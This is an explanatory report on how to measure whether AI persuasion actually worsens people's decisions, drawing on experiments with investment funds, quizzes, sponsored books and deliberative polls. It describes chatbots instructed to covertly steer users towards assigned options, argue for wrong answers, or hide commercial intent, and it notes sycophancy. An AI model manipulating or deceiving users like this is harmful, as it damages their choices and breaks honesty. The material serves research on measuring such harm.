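# Measuring AI Persuasion by Its Effects on People's Decisions

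## What has to be shown before influence counts as harm

AI persuasion is the influence that AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models, have on what people believe and do. Some researchers count the manipulative tactics in a model's writing, often with the help of a second model. Others run experiments to measure whether a conversation with a model changes people's opinions or choices. Developers such as Google DeepMind now do both when they test new models. The two methods measure different things, and a conversation full of manipulative tactics does not prove that anybody decided badly because of it.

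Take a user with $10,000 to invest who asks a chatbot to help her choose between two funds that track the same share index. The chatbot recommends one of them and adds that the offer closes at midnight. No such deadline exists. She buys the recommended fund that evening. Later a program that scans transcripts for manipulation flags the conversation for false urgency. The flag is evidence of harm only if all of the following hold:

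1. The false deadline was really there. The transcript contains the words "closes at midnight", but whether the offer closes then is a fact about the fund company, and a true deadline is useful information.
2. She took it in. People skim chatbot replies, and she may have read only the name of the fund.
3. It moved a belief or a preference. She came to think that she had to decide that night, say, or came to like the fund more.
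4. Her choice changed. She bought a fund that she would not otherwise have bought.
5. The new choice was worse for her. If the recommended fund has the lower fees, the false deadline did her a favour.

Psychologists have long split persuasion into stages of this sort. The Communication Initiative, a network for development communication, describes an early scheme of attention, comprehension and acceptance, which the social psychologist William McGuire later expanded to twelve steps. The more links a chain has, the less likely it is that all of them hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links held in four out of five cases where the links before it held. Then about one flag in three would mark a harmful decision.

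### Terms

From here on, persuasion means any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them or exploiting their fear. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use the terms similarly in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, where they contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body.

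Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. A false deadline clearly counts, because it is a trick that produces pressure. Nagging is harder to classify, since it hides nothing and need not involve a falsehood. Some accounts also require an intention to manipulate, which a language model may not have, but the working definition above does not require one.

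It also leaves out the result, which some others include. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, an article for Google DeepMind, describes harmful manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. Under that definition, a false deadline that steered the user into the cheaper fund would not count as harmful manipulation, and nobody could call a conversation manipulative before knowing how it turned out.

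A manipulative cue is a tactic that a reader can identify in the text of a conversation, such as an appeal to guilt or a false deadline, whether or not it works. O'Keefe (2003) argued that persuasion research in general should define message variables by intrinsic features of the message and never by its effects. If "fear appeal" means "a message that frightened people", then the finding that fear appeals frighten people is true by definition.

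A detector is a classifier, usually itself a language model, that scores a conversation for manipulative cues or other patterns of influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, inducing doubt in one's environment, inducing doubt in one's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Such scores can be used to calculate a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative cues under given instructions. Akbulut and colleagues calculated it as the share of the model's responses containing at least one cue.

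Efficacy is how far a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control condition. Only an outcome study can measure it, because such a study records what people believe, choose or do after an AI interaction, and not only what the AI said. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen explains that a test of the model alone can show that its replies contain persuasive arguments, but not how well they will work. That depends on who reads them, what that person already thought, how long the exchange lasts and where it takes place.

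### Process harm and outcome harm

"Harm" has two meanings in this literature. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which a person suffers when manipulation subverts her reasoning, whatever follows, from outcome harm, which comes from the result of the persuasion. Either can occur without the other. Someone may give a parent good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to, and the child falls ill although the parent's reasoning was intact. A false deadline may hurry an investor into the better fund, which is process harm with a good outcome.

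El-Sayed and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on process harm, partly because outcomes are hard to judge from outside. For example, advice to count calories can help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight. Outcomes also have many causes besides the conversation, whereas people widely agree that manipulation is bad in itself. El-Sayed and colleagues add that process harm makes outcome harm likely, because a person whose reasoning has suffered is more apt to choose badly. This is plausible, but it is still a prediction about people, and any inference from a flagged conversation to a harmful decision depends on it. Akbulut and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier paper, treat the link as an open question. They suggest that if the association turned out to be strong, developers could use a model's observable behaviour before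 release as a stand-in for its later effects.

Suppose the manipulation fails because the user sees the deadline, finds it suspicious and calmly compares the fees. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect the person's autonomy and tries to subvert it. But her reasoning was undamaged, so it is not obvious what the harm is. It may be more natural to say that the attempt wronged her without harming her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several reasons for thinking that it did wrong her. One comes from the philosopher Claudia Mills, who holds that a manipulator uses reasons as "causal levers" and does not care whether they are good ones. The manipulator therefore treats the other person as a device to operate.

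Manipulation can also seem wrong when it is kindly meant and helps the target. The encyclopedia describes a case in which Tonya has left an abusive partner and feels tempted to return, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. She benefits, and the friend may have been right on balance, but it still seems that an honest way of helping her would have been better. If damage to the target were the only thing wrong with manipulation, there would be no reason to prefer the honest way. Manipulation is therefore commonly considered wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always something to be said against it, though other considerations can outweigh that.

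Some philosophers dispute the view that manipulation wrongs people in itself. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is "not even typically bad", because much of it merely eases social life. Sarah Buss points out that manipulated people still make their own choices, and denies that they lose their autonomy. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only where it infringes some independent right. This report does not need to settle the dispute. If manipulation wrongs people in itself, a correct flag is grounds for complaint about the chatbot even without an outcome study, but it does not show whether the user is poorer.

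To decide whether an event harmed someone, most philosophers of harm make a comparison. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* sets out the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Northcott, in *Harm and Causation*, defends a version in which harm is always relative to a contrast. The investment case shows why researchers need to state the contrast. The user may be worse off than if the same chatbot had not given her a false deadline, but better off than if she had used no chatbot and left the money in an account that paid nothing. In an experiment, the contrast is called the comparator. It is the condition researchers compare with the AI interaction, such as no advice, static text, a neutral chatbot or a human persuader.

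Akbulut and colleagues chose static text. Their control group read information cards, which were themselves slanted towards one option, while the other participants talked to a model that argued for one option. The difference between the groups is therefore the effect of a partisan conversation over partisan reading, which is some way from the effect of a false deadline. They use the resulting change in beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. In their investment task the model pushed some people towards a stable fund and others towards a risky one, and a move in the direction of the push counted either way. So the measure reaches the fourth link of the chain and stops short of the fifth. Akbulut and colleagues say themselves that outcome harm also requires the change to go against the person's interests, and research ethics forbade them to inflict real losses. To get to the fifth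 link a study needs a decision benchmark, a standard for calling one choice better than another for the person who made it. (The European Union's AI Act asks for more again: harm that is "significant".)

### The choice nobody observes

Gausen defines influence as an AI system convincing a person to do, believe or feel something that they otherwise would not. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened. The user bought the fund after the conversation, but we can't see what she would have bought that same evening without the deadline. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and more detailed transcripts do not remove it.

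Suppose the chatbot recommends a fund that charges $60 a year on $10,000, while an otherwise identical fund charges $10. A hypothetical table shows what is missing by listing two possible results for each of five users, one for a conversation with the false deadline and one for the same conversation without it.

| User | Yearly fee without the deadline | Yearly fee with the deadline | Effect of the deadline |
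|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $10 | $60 | +$50 |
| Ben | $60 | $60 | $0 |
| Chloe | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Dev | $60 | $10 | −$50 |
| Ella | $10 | $60 | +$50 |
| Average | $30 | $40 | +$10 |

The deadline costs Ana and Ella $50 a year each. Ben would have bought the expensive fund anyway. Dev, who was about to buy it, finds the deadline suspicious, checks the fees and switches. The treatment effect, which is the average difference in an outcome caused by assignment to one condition instead of another, is $10 a year here. If the investor with the flagged conversation bought the expensive fund, she could be in the same position as Ana, Ben or Ella, because the transcript, the flag and the purchase look the same for all three.

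In a real study, researchers see only one of the two fees for each person. Random assignment lets them estimate the average effect, though not the effect on any individual. If a coin flip decides who is shown the deadline, nothing about the users affects which group they land in. Each group's fees are then a fair sample from the matching column, and the difference between the two group averages estimates the $10.

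With five people the estimate is poor. The groups differ by about $33 if the deadline goes to Ana and Ben, but the deadline seems to save users about $17 if it goes to Chloe and Dev. The estimates average exactly $10 over all possible draws of two people, and with thousands of users a single draw will usually give an estimate close to that average. This is why Gausen calls randomised trials the gold standard for measuring influence on people.

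Without the coin flip, a comparison can get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose the chatbot produces the false deadline only for Ben and Dev, who are already leaning towards the expensive fund and would each pay $60 without it. With the deadline, Ben still pays $60 but Dev pays $10, so their average falls to $35 and the deadline saves them $25 on average. A detector flags their two conversations, and the three unflagged users pay $10 each. Because flagged users pay $25 more on average than unflagged users, the deadline appears to have cost them money.

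Even a perfect trial may not reveal the fraction negatively affected, which is the share of people a change makes worse off. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) considers a test in which half of the users shown each version of a page click on it. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have made every clicker stop clicking and every non-clicker start. The average effect is zero in both cases, so a zero average does not show that a change is harmless. A trial can still put limits on the fraction negatively affected.

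In the table, 60 percent would choose the cheap fund without the deadline and 40 percent would choose it with the deadline. The deadline must therefore have moved at least 20 percent to the worse fund. It can have moved at most 60 percent, since only 60 percent would have chosen the cheap fund without it. The true figure is 40 percent, but a trial that recorded only the final purchases could only place it between 20 and 60 percent, however many people took part.

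The range is wider still for the question that a flag usually raises, which is whether the cue was to blame in this particular case. Of the people who meet the deadline, 60 percent buy the expensive fund. The share of those buyers who owe the purchase to the deadline is somewhere between a third and all of them. (In the table it is two out of three.)

Kallus shows that researchers can narrow such ranges by collecting facts about people beforehand. If the researchers had asked each user at the start which fund she was leaning towards, and the answers had predicted exactly what she would buy without the deadline, the range for the fraction negatively affected would have shrunk to the true 40 percent. Real answers predict people's choices less accurately.

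A more basic worry is that the missing entries may not exist. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the LSE philosopher Adam Wingårdh argues that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without it. If so, some cells in the table have no true value to discover. The difference between two randomised groups would still be real, since both groups made their purchases, but it would be safer to read it as a change in the chance of a bad purchase than as a sum of individual losses.

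Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, note that researchers use "harm" in three senses: a worse average outcome, a single bad result traced back to its cause, and the fraction of people negatively affected. In the table, these are $10, two in three, and 40 percent respectively. Yan and colleagues then ask how a treatment leaves people worse off. A false deadline might work by changing the user's opinion of the fund. That opinion would be a mediator, a variable through which a treatment produces part of its effect. The deadline might also work directly, by leaving her no time to look up the fees.

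The direct and mediated routes can cancel each other out. Yan and colleagues construct a population in which each route harms a different half of the people, but the other route offsets the harm, so nobody ends up worse off. To separate the routes, a researcher would need to know what a user would buy if she saw the deadline but kept the opinion of the fund that she would have had without it. No experiment can put a user in that position, and randomised data, combined with further assumptions about how the mediator behaves, give only a range for the harm along each route.

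## How to tell that a decision got worse

Suppose a chatbot persuades a user to move her savings from a bank account into shares. She will probably end up richer, so the chatbot helped her if the standard is wealth, but it harmed her if the standard is what she asked for, which was something safe. How she feels about the decision a year later may depend mostly on the stock market. An experiment can establish that the conversation changed her choice, but whether the choice got worse may depend on the decision benchmark, the standard someone picks to judge it. Benchmarks that assume less about what is good for people tend to apply to fewer choices.

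### Dominated options

A dominated option leaves the chooser worse off than an available alternative in every circumstance. If two shops sell the same book and one charges more, we don't need to know a buyer's tastes to say that she should choose the cheaper shop. This benchmark assumes only that the options are identical apart from what they cost or pay, and that the chooser prefers more money to less.

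Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, included a choice of this kind in an online experiment. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money per period for six periods, with 400 units worth £1. Investors first decided how much to put into an index fund every period, from 15 to 100 units, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70 percent chance of rising by 30 percent, and otherwise fell by 10 percent. Investors then chose between two funds that tracked this index. Fund A charged 2 units per order and 9 percent of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per order and 3 percent of the final value.

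For almost any given investment, one fund is better however the index moves. If she invests *x* units per period through fund A, *x* − 2 units reach the index and she keeps 91 percent of what they become. Through fund B, *x* − 6 units reach the index and she keeps 97 percent. The index multiplies both amounts by the same number, so the better fund is the one with the larger value of (*x* − 2) × 0.91 and (*x* − 6) × 0.97. The two are equal when 0.06*x* = 4, so *x* is about 66.7 units. Fund A is better below that point and fund B above it.

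| Invested per period | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 | A, by 1.30 |
| 80 | 78 × 0.91 = 70.98 | 74 × 0.97 = 71.78 | B, by 0.80 |

The final payout from the fund is the figure in the table times a growth factor. The factor is about 16.6 if the index rises in all six periods and about 4.2 if it falls in all six. Someone who invests 45 units and picks fund B therefore always loses between 5 and 22 units.

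Investors committed to an amount to invest before they saw the exact fees or received any advice. So one fund was already better for each investor when the advice began, and the advice could affect only which fund they chose.

The final sample had 3,700 people from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Of these, 300 invested without advice. Another 600 talked to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and appeared simply as an AI adviser. A further 600 talked to the same chatbot presented as their bank's. They knew that another participant, who played the bank, could earn a bonus from their choice, but not which choice would trigger it. The next 600 got their advice from another participant, who earned £2.50 if they bought a particular fund, and 200 more were advised on the same terms by people who said they worked as financial advisers. (The rest of the sample played the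 banks and the advisers.)

A random draw decided which fund each adviser should promote. The chatbot knew the fees and the amount invested. Its instructions were to steer undecided investors subtly towards the assigned fund and never to admit favouring it, but they included no arguments to use. When Greubel and colleagues asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99 percent of 1,000 test cases, so an inability to identify the better fund does not explain the bad advice.

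Without advice, 63.7 percent of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so with advice.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of better choices by 23.6 percentage points or lowered it by 29.3, depending on its instructions. Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Both chatbots moved people further than lay advisers did, but their advantage over professionals was smaller and less certain.

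This is harm in the full sense of the five-link chain. When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, it must have moved at least 29 percent of investors from the better fund to the worse one, and could have moved as many as 64 percent. But the size of its influence does not measure the harm. The chatbot was very persuasive, but because the fund it promoted was chosen at random, the average quality of decisions barely changed. Across both kinds of instruction, about 61 percent of its users chose the better fund, compared with 64 percent of people who had no advice.

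The results also differed by the amount invested. Without advice, 87.7 percent of people who invested 67 units or more chose the better fund, which for them was fund B, compared with only 28.1 percent of those who invested less, for whom fund A was better. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people chose the fund with the lower percentage fee, which resembles the expense ratio of a real fund. Choosing by that fee always leads to fund B, which is the better choice only for large investors. When the neutral chatbot promoted fund A, it cut the share of better choices to 48.4 percent among large investors and raised it to 74.4 percent among small investors. The chatbot was following the same instruction both times, and a reader of the transcripts could tell good advice from bad only by knowing how much each person had invested and calculating which fund was better.

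The arguments would not have revealed which advice was bad either. Greubel and colleagues had a language model sort them by type, and 90.8 percent of the AI conversations referred to the funds' fees, which is what an investor should have been thinking about. Even if every conversation in favour of the better fund mentioned fees, at least four in five of those in favour of the worse fund must have mentioned them too.

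The researchers also had the model rate each conversation's persuasiveness from 1 to 9. AI advice averaged 6.22 and human advice 4.73, and each additional rating point was associated with a 6.6-percentage-point higher chance that the investor bought the promoted fund. Since the promoted fund was the better one about half the time, a high rating did not indicate harm.

When one option dominates another, we know which is worse but not how much the difference matters, and here the mistakes were tiny. The most that anyone could lose by picking the wrong fund was about 13 pence, and an investor who put in 80 units lost about 2 pence on average. A human adviser could earn £2.50 from the same choice. Investors may have had little reason to check the advice, and might check more carefully if their own pension were at stake. But small stakes also make such an experiment possible, since few ethics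 boards would approve a study in which a chatbot's advice could lose people a lot of money.

Even in this experiment, the benchmark cannot be used to judge how much people should invest. A cautious person can sensibly choose 15 units and a bold one 100. If the chatbot had persuaded people to put more into the index, nobody could have used dominance to tell whether they were worse off. The investment task that Akbulut and colleagues used, with a stable fund and a risky one, has the same problem.

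Real products also tend to differ in more than price. One fund may come with better service or an app the customer already uses, and American regulators accept that such benefits can justify recommending the more expensive product, but they do not accept that recommendation when the products differ only in price. Greubel and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which a firm should not recommend a product if an equivalent one is never worse and sometimes better, unless it documents something about the client that makes the first product the better choice. An auditor could apply this rule directly to recommendations, without deciding whether the conversation was manipulative.

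### Correct answers

Many questions have a right answer even though no option is dominated, and a researcher can count how often people get it right. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this with a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They gave 888 people ten questions each on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Each question had two possible answers, and people were paid for correct ones. Other papers often cite the study as Schoenegger et al., after the first author of an earlier version.

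Of these quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, and 354 chatted with another participant who earned money by persuading them. A random draw for each question decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that the advice might be unhelpful.

People working alone got 70.2 percent of answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1 percent, not far above guessing, when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, accuracy was 78.0 percent and 62.4 percent respectively. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues used the model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy was 75.3 percent alone, 83.6 percent with truthful persuasion and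 57.8 percent with deceptive persuasion. Claude's two figures average about 69 percent, so, as with the funds, a persuader that was honest half the time left average performance almost unchanged.

This benchmark applies to more decisions than dominance does, because it covers any decision that depends on a checkable fact, such as a drug's safe dose or the deadline for an appeal. It works only if the researcher knows the correct answer and being right benefits the person. In the quiz, being right benefited participants because correct answers earned prize money. Elsewhere, being right doesn't always matter to the person, and people who are misled about the date of a battle usually lose nothing by it.

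Counting right and wrong answers is also crude. A quiz taker whose confidence in the correct answer slips from 51 to 49 percent counts the same as one whose confidence falls from 95 to 5 percent, since both go from right to wrong. Liu and colleagues also asked for confidence ratings, which allow a finer measure. Forecasts add another difficulty, because a sound judgment can turn out wrong. Someone who bets on a 90 percent chance loses one time in ten, and losing doesn't mean she decided badly.

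The result also depends on how long the researcher keeps measuring. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success with right answers showed no significant decline. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time afterwards, down from 72.6 percent before. Some of them had presumably learned to distrust it. A one-question experiment would have missed these changes and overstated how dangerous the model was over a longer exchange.

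### Freedom from known biases

When nobody knows the right answer, a researcher can still look for inconsistency by varying a detail that should not matter and seeing whether people's choices change with it. If they do, at least some people are choosing for a bad reason, even if nobody can tell which ones.

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy, used this method in an August 2025 trial, reported in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). In the trial, 3,793 British and American adults worked through a series of imaginary decisions. One group had no AI. A second could consult an assistant running on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth group also had to use the assistant, but it asked questions to make people reflect instead of offering solutions. The assistant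 had no side to argue for in any group, so the trial measures the effect of help more than of persuasion.

Within each group, a random half saw one version of a scenario and the rest saw another. The table shows the gap between the two halves for the group without AI and for the group that had to consult the ordinary assistant.

| Bias | What differed between the versions | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
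|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | A club had already paid $300 for a hotel room, or only a $30 deposit | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | A taxi driver's last trip on the more reliable route went badly, or well | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | A question about daily US births first mentioned 50,000, or 100 | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |
| Decoy effect | A clearly inferior magazine subscription was on offer, or was not | 10 points | 30 points |

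The assistant reduced the first three biases and increased the fourth. In the decoy scenario, people could buy an online subscription for $59 or a print and online subscription for $125. Half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription that offered less for the same $125. Adding the decoy lowered the share who chose the $59 subscription by about 10 percentage points without AI and by about 30 with it. In its own testing, BIT found that the assistant could identify the decoy as a trick to sell the more expensive package and then recommend that package as the most logical choice. Without the decoy, the assistant tended to warn people against the same package.

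Consistency is a weaker standard than correctness. A club organiser who picks the hotel in both versions of the sunk-cost scenario shows no bias, but has turned down a free library room with better facilities and parking. The anchoring result seems to meet the higher standard, because the assistant also brought people's estimates close to the true figure of about 9,900 births a day. But it may have done so just by telling them a number, in which case the closer estimates are weak evidence that they reasoned better.

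The method also depends on the varied detail being irrelevant to the decision, an assumption that can easily fail, as the sunk-cost scenario shows. A club that has paid only the $30 deposit still owes $270 if it uses the hotel, while a club that has paid $300 owes nothing more. An organiser with some unstated reason to prefer the hotel, perhaps that members already know the way there, could sensibly keep the booking if the club had paid $300 but drop it if the club had paid only $30. Some of the 29-point gap may therefore reflect sensible decisions rather than sunk-cost errors.

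BIT also asked participants whether it is acceptable to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether it is acceptable to push a man in front of the train to save the five. Far more people approve of diverting the train. The reflective assistant narrowed this gap by about 14 points, which BIT describes as more consistent decision-making. Whether it is an improvement depends on a dispute in ethics. A follower of Kant can hold that pushing the man uses him as a mere means and diverting the train does not. Anyone who accepts that distinction would say the assistant made people's judgments worse.

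Two other findings limit what we can conclude from the trial. When BIT took the assistant away and gave everyone new decoy and sunk-cost problems, the groups no longer differed, so there was no sign that people had learned anything. Many participants also dropped out of the groups with compulsory AI. Only 70 percent of those who started with the ordinary compulsory assistant finished, and 65 percent of those with the reflective one, compared with 94 percent of those without AI. The people who finished were younger and richer than those who left. BIT calculated that if the missing people had given the answers least favorable to the results, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

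### Choosing again once informed

Another approach is to let people judge for themselves. The researcher tells them how they were influenced and offers the choice again. If someone changes her mind, that is some evidence against her first decision. This method assumes only that people judge better once they know how they were influenced, so the researcher doesn't need a theory of what is good for them.

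*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Among participants who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, 22.4 percent chose one. When a chatbot placed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8 percent did. The share was 61.2 percent when the chatbot was told to persuade. It was still 55.5 percent when participants saw a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and 40.7 percent when the chatbot was told to hide its intent.

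These are large changes in choice, but the sponsored books were on average no worse than the others, because sponsorship was random. In the chat groups, each query returned the five books that best matched the request, and one of the five, chosen at random, was sponsored. A reader who let the chatbot decide got a random book from a shortlist that suited her, when she might have picked her favourite, which could be a real loss but perhaps a small one.

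Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued their books by offering each participant a dollar in place of the book. If the chatbot had pushed people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the money. But 37.6 percent kept the book after persuasion, compared with 33.1 percent after search, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced genuine conviction.

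This result doesn't rule out harm. The 95 percent interval for how often the persuaded group kept their books, compared with the search group, runs from 4.7 points lower to 13.8 points higher. Persuasion moved the share choosing a sponsored book by about 39 points, so a drop of 4.7 points overall could mean a drop of about 12 points among the people it moved, if nobody else was affected. The comparison with the neutral chatbot leaves less room for harm. The persuaded group kept their books 7.4 points more often than the neutral chatbot group, with an interval from 1.8 points lower to 16.5 points higher.

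Because the test offers one dollar, it can also detect a loss of value only in people who value their favourite book at more than a dollar and the sponsored book at less. Someone who valued her favourite at 60 cents and the sponsored book at 20 cents would take the dollar either way. Nearly two thirds of participants preferred the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and in a pilot almost everyone took the money when the offer was $2.

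More fundamentally, people made this choice before reading a page, right after a conversation in which the chatbot had praised the sponsored book and played down the rest. Good advice and successful deception would both leave people convinced at that moment, so their decision to keep the book doesn't show which one they received.

Salvi and colleagues then told participants about the sponsorship, including which books had been promoted, and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by 5.2 points in both the persuasion group and the group with the concealed persuader, and by 5.0 points in the group that had seen labels. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with search. In the persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book gave it up, and 5 people who had given theirs up decided to keep it.

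These 26 people may have marked the book down to correct a mistake, because they had trusted the chatbot's praise and then learned that it was advertising. Or they may have rejected the book in protest because they resented being manipulated, even though they might have enjoyed it. Salvi and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and describe the drop as reactance, psychologists' term for resisting pressure.

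The labelled group's results offer some support for resentment as an explanation. Its members knew, or could have known, which books were sponsored, so they should have had less to correct, but they gave up their books just as often. Still, only about 40 percent of them reported noticing any bias, so the disclosure may have been new information to many of them. The drop in the neutral chatbot group is harder to explain as correction, because that chatbot had described all books in the same way and about three quarters of its users had not chosen a sponsored book.

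Splitting the results by the book people chose would help. If they were correcting a mistake, those with sponsored books should account for nearly all of the drop, whereas people who resented the whole exercise might also give up books that nobody had promoted. Offering a different book instead of cash would help even more. A reader who has corrected her judgment has some reason to pick another title from the shortlist, but the keep-or-cash test only lets her keep the book or give it up.

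Until someone runs such a test, the 5 points could overstate or understate the share of bad choices. Resentment may inflate the figure, and so may a wish to please researchers who have just explained that the study was about manipulation. But people also like to appear consistent and tend to defend what they have already chosen, and some of the false impressions the chatbot created may have survived the explanation, which would make the figure too low.

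### Agreement with informed deliberation

For political opinions there is usually no dominated option or answer key, and people who learn that a chatbot has influenced them may not know what they would otherwise have thought. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing the chatbot's influence with that of a process most people would accept as fair. That process is the deliberative poll, which political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and the organisers ask for their views again.

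A deliberative poll is an attractive benchmark because people who disagree about ranked-choice voting can still agree that it is a decent way to make up one's mind about the issue. If chatbots move opinion in the same direction as the poll does, that is some reason to think their influence is benign, while a different direction may mean something is wrong.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as voting rules, energy, taxes and the regulation of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed a policy topic with the model, and the others chatted about travel. Although the models had no instructions to persuade, about 44 percent of those who discussed policy said afterwards that the conversation had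 changed their views.

Across the proposals, the average shifts after these conversations went in broadly the same direction as the shifts in the polls. The association was statistically significant for the political questions and the questions about chatbots, but absent among people who had talked about travel. The six models had nearly the same effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

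The chatbots did not reproduce a well-known effect of deliberation, the narrowing of the gap between parties. In the original polls, the average Democrat and the average Republican moved 0.31 points closer on a scale from 0 to 10, but the gap did not change significantly after the AI conversations. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly, though not significantly more than among the people who had discussed travel. Hewitt and colleagues suspect the cause is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but did not test this.

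In an experiment with 1,500 participants across 30 decision environments, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that AI advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, even though the advice was sycophantic. Making the advice more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not reverse it. This convergence is not necessarily good, because people with different tastes often ought to choose differently.

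Agreement with deliberation has limits as a benchmark. It concerns averages, so it cannot show that any particular person's opinion improved. Because a correlation ignores scale, a model that moved everyone three times as far as a deliberative poll did would score just as well. A chatbot could also produce the right shifts by the wrong means, such as inventing statistics that favour the side deliberating citizens came to prefer. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar outcomes do not imply similar mechanisms, and advise developers not to train models towards the benchmark.

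They also discuss weaknesses in the standard itself. Somebody has to select the briefing material, and no selection is perfectly neutral. The idea that free discussion among equals is the right way to form opinions comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. They left out some issues, including immigration, because polls go out of date. A model might even have important information that the participants in a poll lacked, and the benchmark would then penalise it for informing people better.

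### Satisfaction and regret

Asking people whether they are happy with what they chose can miss a decision that got worse, because the chatbot may have changed the minds of the people answering. If it persuaded them completely, they will be satisfied with a bad choice. Still, these surveys are cheap and can be used for any decision, including those for which every other benchmark fails.

In the fund experiment, investors rated the neutral chatbot's advice 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Ratings fell only slightly, while the share of better choices dropped from 87 to 34 percent. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt a firm to review its chatbot, but investors still rated the harmful advice well.

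In the bookshop experiment, people who used the persuasive chatbot rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for those who used the search page. But the chatbot users were no more confident that the book would suit them and no more likely to say they would read it, so they seem to have enjoyed the conversation itself. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic models harmed users' judgment, yet users still trusted and preferred them. If this pattern is typical, satisfaction scores can rise as decisions get worse.

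Regret expressed some time after a decision should be more informative, because the good feelings from the conversation have faded and the consequences have begun to appear. But for many decisions, the person never recognises the consequences. Someone who buys the more expensive of two otherwise identical funds sees her savings grow and has no reason to notice that they could have grown faster. Chat logs also miss some regret, because only some users come back to express it.

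Regret also depends on luck. In the taxi scenario, BIT told participants that 11 percent of drivers on one route arrive late and 15 percent on the other. After a single bad trip on the better route, far more people wanted to switch to the worse one. People who judge their past decisions this way will regret good gambles that failed and feel proud of reckless ones that succeeded. A single user's regret is therefore weak evidence that their decision was bad, but in a large randomised trial the luck should even out between the groups, so a difference in average regret could still be evidence that decisions got worse.

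Persuasion can also change the standards people later use to judge their decisions. Suppose a chatbot persuades a student to give up music for law, and law school teaches her to value what lawyers have. At forty she is content and thinks her earlier ambitions were childish. If she had stayed with music, she might be just as content and think lawyers had the worse life. In that case, we couldn't use her satisfaction to judge whether the chatbot had led her to the better career.

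### Choices without a right answer

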